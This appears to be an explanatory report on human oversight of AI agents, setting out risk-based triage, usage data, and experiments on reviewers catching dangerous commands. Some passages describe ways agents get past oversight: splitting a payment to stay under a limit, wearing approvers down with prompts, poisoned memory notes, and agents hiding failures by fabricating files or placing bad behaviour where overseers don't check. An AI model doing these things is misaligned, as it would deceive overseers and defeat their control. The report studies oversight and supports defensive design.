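The third position is that software should check every action an agent takes, even small, routine payments, and a person should decide only the few that are serious, irreversible or uncertain. Its supporters argue that people cannot keep up with the number of actions agents take, and that asking people about every one wastes the attention that serious cases need.

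### Why people cannot check everything

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls the problem of volume "oversight saturation". Agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can follow, and the gap widens with each agent an organisation adds. Reviewers start to trust the output without checking it or to approve requests by reflex, and over time they may lose the knowledge needed to spot errors. Because reviewers keep approving requests, a company may not notice the problem until long after it began.

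A company that can afford enough reviewers to handle the volume may still find that they miss errors. The invoice company could have people approve all 12,000 daily actions, at ten seconds each, for about €1,300 a day. But if 20 of those actions are wrong, each reviewer would see nearly 3,000 requests a day and only about five errors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* that frequent prompts can lead users to approve requests without reading them carefully.

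### Who holds this position

Much of the public support for this position comes from a US consultation. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, invited comments on how to secure AI agents through its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) count more than 80 substantive replies and identify a common theme, that human oversight should increase with an agent's autonomy and the stakes. They find it in the replies of ServiceNow, Intuit, Okta and Docusign. Docusign, a contract-signing company, gives the example of a $1 million renewal that goes through without a checkpoint.

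Microsoft argued in its reply that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Perplexity, which runs AI search and agent products, replied with the paper by Li and colleagues. They propose "risk-aware autonomy", in which the user sets a risk threshold and the agent asks for confirmation only when it estimates that an action exceeds it. They present this as a promising research direction, not a proven method.

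In its reply, Anthropic (2026) describes the goal as "not unsupervised agents but well-designed oversight". It wants agents to present a plan before they start, ask when they are unsure and flag actions that are hard to undo. People would set the direction, review the output and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic still calls approval of individual actions "an important backstop", so people would have a larger role than in a system that calls them in only for exceptions.

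These companies have a commercial interest in whether agents can run without human review. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement among commenters that security concerns are holding back the adoption of agents. A company that sells agents would naturally favour oversight that reassures customers without slowing the product down.

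In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic also advises against rules that require people to approve every action, which it expects to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It recommends that policymakers focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene. Its evidence is that experienced users of its coding agent tend to stop approving each action and instead interrupt the agent when they need to redirect it.

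That evidence shows how users choose to work, but not whether the change made their work safer. Anthropic itself notes that software is comparatively easy to test, while checking an agent's work in finance, law or medicine may take significant effort. The recommendation also goes further than the argument about friction supports. Anthropic thinks it is too early to mandate any specific form of interaction, which seems to rule out even a law requiring approval only for very large payments. Such a law might require the invoice company to make 20 approvals a day instead of 12,000.

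### How to sort the actions

A company can help decide which actions need a person by asking whether it can undo the action, how much harm the action could do, how soon an error would show and how confident the agent is. Singapore's IMDA uses a similar list of triggers for approval: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. Reid and colleagues would also have a person review actions that are new to the system or affect outsiders.

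Irreversible actions seem rare overall. When Anthropic had its model classify nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, almost half of those calls were for software engineering, and the model classified each call in isolation. Payments alone make up one in twelve of the invoice agent's actions, or about 8%. Sending every irreversible action to a person would still create at least 1,000 requests a day, so the company has to sort its payments further.

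| Action | Can the company undo it? | When would an error show? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and comparing (steps 1–7 and 9) | Nothing has changed yet | When software checks the payment against the records | Software |
| Writing to the supplier (step 8) | No, but it can send a correction | When the supplier replies | Software for standard wording, a person for anything else |
| Posting to the ledger (step 10) | Yes, with a correcting entry | When staff reconcile the accounts | Software |
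| Paying (step 11) | Often not | Soon if the supplier gets too little, perhaps never if it gets too much | Software for routine payments, a person for exceptions |
| Closing the case (step 12) | Yes, by reopening it | Perhaps never, if nobody looks at closed cases | Software, with an audit of a sample |

To decide which payments are exceptions, the company can compare the loss that review would be expected to prevent with the cost of review. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *r* the cost of one review. Review is worthwhile when *p* × *c* × *L* is greater than *r*. Checking an invoice properly might take three minutes, which costs €2 at €40 an hour. If one payment in 10,000 is wrong, an error loses the whole payment and the reviewer catches every error, then review pays for itself on payments above €20,000. If the reviewer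 catches only half the errors, the cut-off doubles to €40,000.

*p* is higher when the agent is unsure. If one in 100 of the payments it is unsure about is wrong, a perfect reviewer is worth the cost for payments above €200. *L* is lower when a payment can be reversed or an error is caught early, because the company can get more of its money back. Payments to new suppliers or changed bank accounts should go to a person whatever the amount. Otherwise a fraudster could become an established supplier by sending a small invoice first.

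Suppose that on a normal day 20 payments are over €20,000, another ten go to new suppliers or changed accounts, 50 have documents that don't match, and the agent is unsure about another 20. A reviewer could check these 100 cases in five hours, spending three minutes on each. Checking all 12,000 actions in the same five hours would leave one and a half seconds for each.

The automated checks also stop some harmless actions, which adds to the reviewer's work. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the invoice company would have about 120 needless stops a day, and reviewing them would take another six hours. At a rate of 0.1%, it would have only 12. Li and colleagues also call false alarms a major issue in detecting prompt injections. This approach therefore depends on software that both catches dangerous actions and rarely stops harmless ones.

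### When the sorting is wrong

People who want more human review can object that sorting is itself a judgement, and that a reviewer never sees a dangerous action the system has classed as routine. For example, the company may have misjudged *p*. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, rather than one in 10,000, the cut-off should be €2,000, and the company would be letting through many payments worth reviewing.

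The agent's uncertainty is an imperfect guide to when to call in a person. Anthropic found that its coding agent asked for clarification on 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate on the simplest. This suggests that the agent can detect to some extent when it needs help, but Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. It also stops for many reasons other than danger. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of the agent's stops were to offer a choice of approaches and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

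An agent can also be confident and wrong. Anthropic's reply to the consultation gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete the past month's emails and those from a particular person. The user means only that person's emails from the past month, but the agent deletes all the emails from that month and all the emails from that person. If the agent sees only one meaning, it has no reason to ask. Anthropic acknowledges that whether an action is consequential often depends on context the model cannot see. A €3,000 payment may look routine to an agent that does not know the company is suing the supplier.

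Fixed rules can handle part of this problem. Li and colleagues argue that agents need at least one layer of conventional code that blocks prohibited actions whatever the model produces. Their examples include lists of permitted tools and limits on how often an agent can make financial transactions. The invoice company can use such code to detect a new bank account or a payment over €20,000 and send those cases to a person, regardless of the agent's confidence. The code would miss the payment to the supplier the company is suing unless somebody had recorded the lawsuit.

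Audits can show whether the cut-off is in the right place. A careful auditor who checks 50 of the routine payments each day will have checked 5,000 after 100 working days. She should find about five errors if one payment in 1,000 is wrong, and probably none if the rate is one in 10,000. The company can then correct its estimate, though it will have had some losses by then.

A reviewer who must approve every action, and has ten seconds for each, still has to choose which requests to read properly. She usually leaves no record of how she chose.

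### Harmless steps that add up

A rule that checks one action at a time can miss harm spread across several. Suppose a reviewer holds a €60,000 payment for exceeding a limit, and the agent splits it into four payments of €15,000. Each is below the limit, so all four go out. Having a person approve every action has the same weakness. VPN Central's *Microsoft Red Team Warns Agentic AI Systems Can Bypass Human Approval Controls* reports that Microsoft's security testers got past human approval in some cases by wearing users down with prompts, and in others by escalating gradually.

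The obvious remedy is to limit the total paid as well as each payment. Li and colleagues suggest access rules that cap the combined risk of an agent's actions. If the company capped unreviewed payments to any one supplier at €20,000 a week, the second payment of €15,000 would go to a person for review.

Caps work less well when the harm can't be added up. Anthropic describes an agent that has no access to the personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters. The agent had permission to read every document it used, and no single step looks dangerous. Harm can also build up over a long period. An agent might read a false note that a supplier is exempt from goods-receipt checks, save it to memory and rely on it weeks later when paying the supplier. By then, the scanning software has already cleared the note, and the payment looks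 routine.

Finding such cases requires reviewing the whole action flow and sometimes earlier flows. Software can do some of this, but the middle position is much weaker if the software reviews only one action at a time. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that agents that are safe individually may not form a safe system, so a company should test them together.

### Deciding without the context

The person called in may know too little to decide well. If one agent matches the documents, another writes to the supplier and a third prepares the payment, the reviewer sees only the end of a long process. Reid and colleagues point out that no single log may contain all the reasoning behind a decision. A person who sees only exceptions may also forget what a normal invoice looks like.

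Reid and colleagues suggest that an agent passing work to another should attach a readable record of the goal, the task and the relevant context. They would also keep some decisions for people so that reviewers maintain their skills. For example, an accounts clerk could process 20 ordinary invoices a day alongside the exceptions. Reviewers also need the power to pause the whole workflow, because the fault may lie in an earlier step and refusing a single action would not fix it.

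People who want no human review have a different objection. If the company grows to 10,000 invoices a day and the share of exceptions stays the same, the reviewer's five hours become 50, and oversight saturation returns. Reid and colleagues would set a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company has to slow its agents, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers. This protects the quality of review, but the number of reviewers then limits how much work the agents can do.

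The company can shorten the queue by blocking payments to unregistered accounts instead of sending them to a reviewer. But someone still has to confirm a new supplier's bank details before the company can pay that supplier's first invoice.

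## How far agents already run without human review

Agents already take many actions that no person approves, especially in software development, though people may still review the plan or the finished work. Usage logs and public code records give some direct evidence of how common each kind of review is. For finance, customer service and other office work, most of the evidence comes from interviews and surveys about what people believe their agents do.

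### Nearly a million tool calls

The largest set of observations comes from a February 2026 Anthropic study that sampled 998,481 tool calls. Claude judged that 73% of the calls had a person in the loop in some way, and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, but these percentages do not show whether a person approved those calls.

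The 73% could be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude's "no human involved" labels were nearly always right, but it sometimes labeled a person as involved when none was. This might happen, for example, when an agent sorts messages that people wrote but nobody is steering it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. But it cannot see what customers do with the results. If the invoice agent worked all day without interruption and a clerk checked its payments in the accounting system that evening, Anthropic's data would show an agent working alone.

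The 73% is a share of tool calls, so an agent that edits files 500 times counts 500 times as much as one that sends a single reminder. It does not measure the share of companies or workflows that keep a person involved.

People were less involved in harder work. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Many companies told the US consultation that oversight should increase with an agent's autonomy, but in this sample it seems to have decreased.

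### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic can follow whole sessions only in its own coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

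Auto-approval and interruption can both become more common as users gain experience, because interrupting the agent partly replaces approving each action. New users who approve each command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users who let the agent run have to step in while it is working. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent as it works.

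The evidence for that reading is incomplete. Anthropic reports the two trends separately, so they do not show that the people who approve everything automatically are also the ones watching. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. And many interruptions have little to do with oversight. Users made 17% of them because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 32% to correct it or supply missing technical context. If that 32% holds for experienced users, they interrupt the agent to correct or inform it in about 3% of turns.

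The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), suggests that people supervise the plan much more than the individual actions. It used a model to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each user message set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

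Stanford University researchers found a similar pattern in Claude conversations from April and May 2026, which Anthropic let them study through a tool that showed only aggregate results. People set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude produced. But in over half of conversations, they gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo.

Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions covers only interactive use, in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. It leaves out jobs that start on a schedule or run inside other software, where a person is least likely to be watching. Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity.

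### Automated review becomes the default

By the summer of 2026, many users had stopped approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives three signs of this:

- A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, so the agent ran commands without asking.
- 62% of users had used that setting at some point or had clicked "don't ask again" for commands to the computer's operating system.
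- Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules to let some commands through, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

Users who received approval requests accepted 97% of them, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. The high approval rate alone does not prove that they were careless. Plans are easier to disagree with than commands, because a user may dislike a plan that is safe, so the gap is not only due to how closely users paid attention. Still, it suggests that people refuse mainly when they are deciding what the agent should do.

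On 14 August, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this "auto mode", software checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic defended the change partly with an experiment in which the software caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. In October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other apps on those plans.

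Under the new default, software approves commands for people who used to approve each one themselves. People who bypassed all checks gain a software reviewer if they accept the new setting. The February figures describe a product that asked users for approval unless they changed a setting. On these plans, users now have to change a setting to be asked, so agents probably run without human approval of each action more often than the February study found. However, more of their actions may pass through some kind of review.

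Three companies that use auto mode still keep people involved in some actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes waiting in the morning. That engineer still reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they are sent. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every tool call when the agent is working on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, the head of platform engineering set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so their practices are weak evidence of what is typical, but they decide which actions need a person much as the invoice company might.

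### Who reads the finished code

An agent that works alone all night may still have its output reviewed in the morning. Some evidence of this comes from GitHub, a site where developers share code. An agent or a person proposes a change in a "pull request", and the change enters the program when someone merges it.

Human review of agents' pull requests seems to have become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, the steady rate for changes written by people. In their account, developers were at first willing to merge agents' work unchecked, then began to treat it much like anyone else's.

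The reviewer was often the person who had given the agent the task. In the sample, 40.1% of agent-written pull requests had no other reviewer, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if this developer counts as independent, and less if not. The developer may be the best reviewer available for checking intent, but a company would usually want someone else to check compliance.

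Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found far less human review. They examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests, merged or not, in fairly popular projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from AI tools, so a person had left a review on just 16%. However, much of the shortfall seems to come from the kind of project. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people reviewed the two at almost the same rate:

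| Recorded review | Agent-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI tools only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The content of the reviews differed more. In these projects, about a quarter of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix an error, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written changes. Duma and colleagues warn that this makes review counts hard to interpret as a measure of human oversight.

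*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent-written pull requests by hand and found no exchange of feedback and no changes by a reviewer in 79% of them. Such involvement appeared in 59% of the pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent, but in only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Codex users may have corrected the work before they submitted it, which would leave no trace on GitHub. The 79% may also include changes that someone read carefully and accepted without comment, since these leave the same record as changes accepted unread.

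### Agents in other kinds of work

The best study of agents across industries, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), is now a year old. It surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. In 68% of those systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. A twelve-step invoice agent would fall within the 68% if it waited for approval after ten steps, before paying, but not if it ran all twelve without approval.

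Only 60 respondents answered the question about steps, so the 68% represents about 41 systems. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and this one leaned towards the researchers' own professional networks. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. A person stepping in may also just be a user typing the next question.

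In 16 of the 20 cases described in the interviews, developers kept control by laying out the agent's sequence of tasks in advance. One agent prepared insurance approvals for clinicians by looking up the coverage, reviewing the medical need and identifying risks, always in that order. Another could write bug reports for engineers but could not change the live system. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in a sandbox with automated checks. Every team that used an AI model to judge outputs also used human reviewers. The model passed low-confidence cases to experts, who also checked a random sample of the rest.

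*Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), a smaller study of twelve companies, found similar caution. It graded each company's most advanced production use on a scale from 0 to 5. Seven companies were at level 1, four at level 2 and one at level 3. At level 2, agents did limited jobs such as writing documentation or analysing faults, and their output had to pass human review, tests or other safeguards before it went further. No participant reported an agent completing a whole stage of development alone. The two studies covered different companies and measured different things, so they cannot show whether agents became more independent between 2025 and 2026.

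Companies can buy agents that run unattended. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 products and names six whose agents can start work when an email arrives or a database changes and finish it with no person involved. Microsoft Copilot Studio and IBM watsonx are among the six. The index records what the products allow, so it does not show how many customers use them this way or check the work later.

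### What managers report

Managers' survey answers about human review differ widely depending on the question. In a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue, more than half said their AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). But *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Dynatrace that found people verify 69% of agents' decisions.

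The two findings could both be true, because Vanson Bourne asked what the AI can do, while Dynatrace's figure is about how many decisions people check. If the invoice company's agent makes 900 routine payments a day alone and a person reviews the other 100, its manager can truthfully say that the agent finishes whole processes without approval. The manager could say the same if the agent made only 100 payments alone and a person reviewed 900.

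Managers may also not know how independently their AI systems run. In the Vanson Bourne survey, the share reporting such independence was 59% for chatbots and virtual agents, 56% for conventional process automation and 54% for tools that write text or code. These technologies work very differently, so the similar answers may reflect a general impression of AI more than knowledge of the controls on each system. People closer to the work can struggle with such questions too. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams at a software organisation, 32 of 33 respondents to one questionnaire said their agent could execute actions such as running commands. The question did not separate what the agent could do from what respondents used it for, or cover how closely it was supervised.

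Business and technology leaders were cautious about agents in July 2025. In a survey of 603 of them, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or less important processes (Fortune, 2025). Workato and Amazon Web Services, which sell automation and cloud services, sponsored the survey.

More recent surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat suggest that companies became more cautious during the summer of 2026. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July, 75% of surveyed organisations with autonomous agents either let them change live systems based on automated tests alone or were building towards this. By August, that share had fallen to 56%, while the share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future had risen from 20% to 42%.

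The 56% includes 32% who already allowed such changes, but only for particular low-risk agents or changes, and 24% who were still building towards allowing them. The 32% is about 38 people, after excluding the 16% of August's 140 respondents who had no autonomous agents.

These respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and each month's survey reached a different group. A change in who answered could therefore look like a change in policy. Suppose 90% of enthusiastic companies and 40% of cautious ones allow or plan unreviewed changes. If enthusiasts made up 70% of the July sample and 32% of the August sample, the overall share would fall from 75% to 56% without any company changing its policy.

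Plumb checked one such difference. People with the final say on AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August, but the share fell within that group too, from 88% to 61%. Job roles are therefore less likely to explain the drop, but the samples could still differ in industry, company size or experience with agents. The share was about two-thirds in the June survey, which Machine Learning Times republished, so it seems to have risen before it fell. Some of the August drop may be real, but VentureBeat would have to survey the same companies repeatedly to find out how much.

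## Do people catch an agent's wrong actions?

Keeping a person in an agent workflow prevents harm only if that person notices when the agent makes a mistake. In the largest experiment on this question, people stopped fewer than one dangerous action in seven. In smaller studies, people caught roughly 40% to 60% of wrong actions, but such actions were much more common in those studies than they would be in a working business.

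### One dangerous command in a long session

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which used it in August 2026 to defend making automated review the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment and approved or refused its commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

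Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The margin of error for the human rate is about two percentage points either way.

Anthropic also reports that the software stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that the software allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

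| | Software stopped it | Software allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company ran a command only when both the person and the software allowed it, it would stop 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. The software alone would stop 89.0%, so adding the person would raise the rate by 0.6 percentage points. Adding the software to the person's review would stop another 800 commands.

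The testers were less likely to catch the commands that the software missed, where their review mattered most. They caught only 6 of those 116 commands (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of the commands that the software stopped. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the software's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands probably looked harmless, which made them hard for both to detect.

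Testers also became less careful as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each of the invoice agent's actions would reach the fiftieth in just over eight minutes. If the company's reviewers then caught 5% of wrong actions for the rest of the day, they would stop about one of the day's 20.

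Fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Testers who clicked quickly could get through more requests, so those who had seen 50 may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it timed the dangerous command at random.

There are better reasons to doubt that 13.6% applies to other reviewers. The testers were not working on their own code and lost nothing if a command did damage. They may also have assumed that commands in a test environment could do little harm. A developer whose own customer database is at risk has more reason to read the request. It is also unclear how much the testers knew about dangerous commands, because Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers" in one place and "paid developers" in another.

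The article gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the software in the experiment. This matters because a reviewer who refused every command would have had a perfect catch rate. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result.

Still, people with more at stake would have to do more than six times better than these testers to match the software. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This also suggests that automated review works better than manual approval, though the evidence is weaker than an experiment because users may have chosen the setting to suit the task.

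Willison (2026), the software developer who assessed StrongDM's factory, accepts that automated review is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that the software missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. The experiment provides little evidence of how well they would do that, because it tested one bad request in a series of routine ones.

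### Defects that pass the checks

Someone approving a stream of commands has little chance to investigate any of them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a slower kind of review, in which people decided for themselves when a piece of work was good enough to hand in.

Researchers gave 36 programmers six short Python programming tasks each. In every task, an agent wrote the code and the participant had to make sure it was right. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a "silent defect", which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

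One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance would show the full charge instead of zero.

Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Average confidence was only slightly lower for failures than for successes, so a company would learn little by asking its reviewers how sure they were.

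Most of those who failed had tried to check the code. The breakdown by Dissanayake and colleagues shows where they went wrong:

| What happened | Failures |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in general terms, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
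| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In two-thirds of the failures, the participant never investigated a specific way the code could be wrong. An accounts clerk would make the same mistake if she approved an invoice with a plausible total without asking whether the goods had arrived.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time went to fixing the defect and retesting the code after finding it, so the difference does not prove that participants would have resolved more defects if they had spent longer.

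People with more skill in Python resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these figures are rough. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same holds in accounting, the invoice company should choose reviewers who know accounts over those who use agents a lot.

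After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. Their success rate on silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of them recognised the defect. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

Participants' alertness may not have lasted long. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

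The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, and one participant said they would check more when the stakes were high. On the other hand, a third of the agent's solutions were silently wrong. Few companies would keep an agent like that, and reviewers of a better one would have less reason to be suspicious.

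### Overseeing an agent on deceptive websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more favourable picture of oversight. For the experiment, the researchers built 16 websites, each with one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates visitors into choices they might not otherwise make. One site had a box already ticked to share the visitor's information.

Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. They could let the recording run to approve the agent's actions, pause it, or skip the task if they disagreed. They did not know the study was about deceptive designs.

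On average across the 16 designs, participants avoided the trick 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time as overseers. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results show an improvement in ten, perfect scores in both conditions in four and worse scores with oversight in two.

Operator deserves some of the credit for the overseers' high scores. When the researchers tested it without an overseer, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five were also where overseers did worst:

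| Deceptive design | Avoided alone | Avoided as overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting already selected | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Average of these five | 33% | 54% |
| Average of the other eleven | 90% | 98% |

Oversight did help on the five harder designs, but people still fell for almost half of those tricks as overseers, compared with two-thirds when working alone. This is a problem for companies that plan to call people in only for exceptions, because a person may decide badly even when the agent is right to ask. The figures for single designs are imprecise because only about 11 people saw each one in each condition.

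Participants often avoided a trick without noticing it, because they tended to end the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Ending the task is a safe response to a strange website. At the invoice company, a reviewer who refused every unfamiliar payment would stop some fraud but also leave many suppliers unpaid.

Participants were also slightly less likely to notice deceptive designs when overseeing an agent, reporting that they noticed nothing in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen. One said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." The recordings may have made this worse, because participants could not take over and explore the site themselves during the task.

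### Why people miss errors

Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also describe anchoring, in which people who see a system's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. A clerk who reads "matched, ready to pay" before opening the documents starts with a conclusion and looks for reasons to doubt it. She might have reached a different conclusion if she had matched the documents herself first.

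Reviewers also become less careful when nothing goes wrong. In the invoice company, one action in 600 is wrong, so a reviewer who reads requests carefully will usually find no errors for more than an hour, and she understandably starts to skim. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed a user who checked an AI system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

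People may be too absorbed in their own task to notice that something is wrong with the agent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people do realistic jobs, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents the researchers had secretly compromised. With only a standard warning at the start, fewer than one in ten noticed anything wrong, and technical professionals did no better than others. Some participants checked the first few results and trusted the rest. The researchers had asked them to finish a job rather than review an agent, but many people who use agents at work are in the same position.

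The amount of material makes careful review harder still. In a survey of about 200 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 69% thought line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce, and about half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes some developers who respond by taking a shortcut and treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. That assumption fails for the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*.

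### How automation erodes the overseer's skill

These lapses can happen within a single session, but *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a slower problem. When a machine takes over routine work, people are left to supervise it and step in when it fails. But doing the routine work kept their skills sharp and taught them what normal operation looked like. As the machine becomes able to do more, people become less prepared for the cases it cannot handle, which are often the hardest.

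Suppose one of the invoice company's suppliers always ships large orders in two deliveries. A clerk who matches invoices by hand learns this and waits for the second delivery before she pays. After a year of approving the agent's payments, she may have forgotten it. Her successor, who has never matched an invoice, may never learn it. Either could approve a full payment when only the first delivery has arrived.

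None of the three experiments tests Bainbridge's argument, because skills erode over months and the experiments were much shorter. The results for Python skill do support one step in the argument, that people who know the work better catch more errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link extended use of AI to weaker skills and less critical thinking, but they say the evidence that this happens with agents is still emerging.

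### When approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues warn that careless approvals could also affect future agents if developers use them as training data. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (86%). A developer who counted each approval as a sign of good work would have added those commands to the training data as successes.

An agent might also learn which failures its overseers are likely to notice, and could then choose plans or explanations that put bad behaviour where they don't check. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures from users, for example by fabricating files. That research doesn't show that the agents learned to do this from careless approvals.

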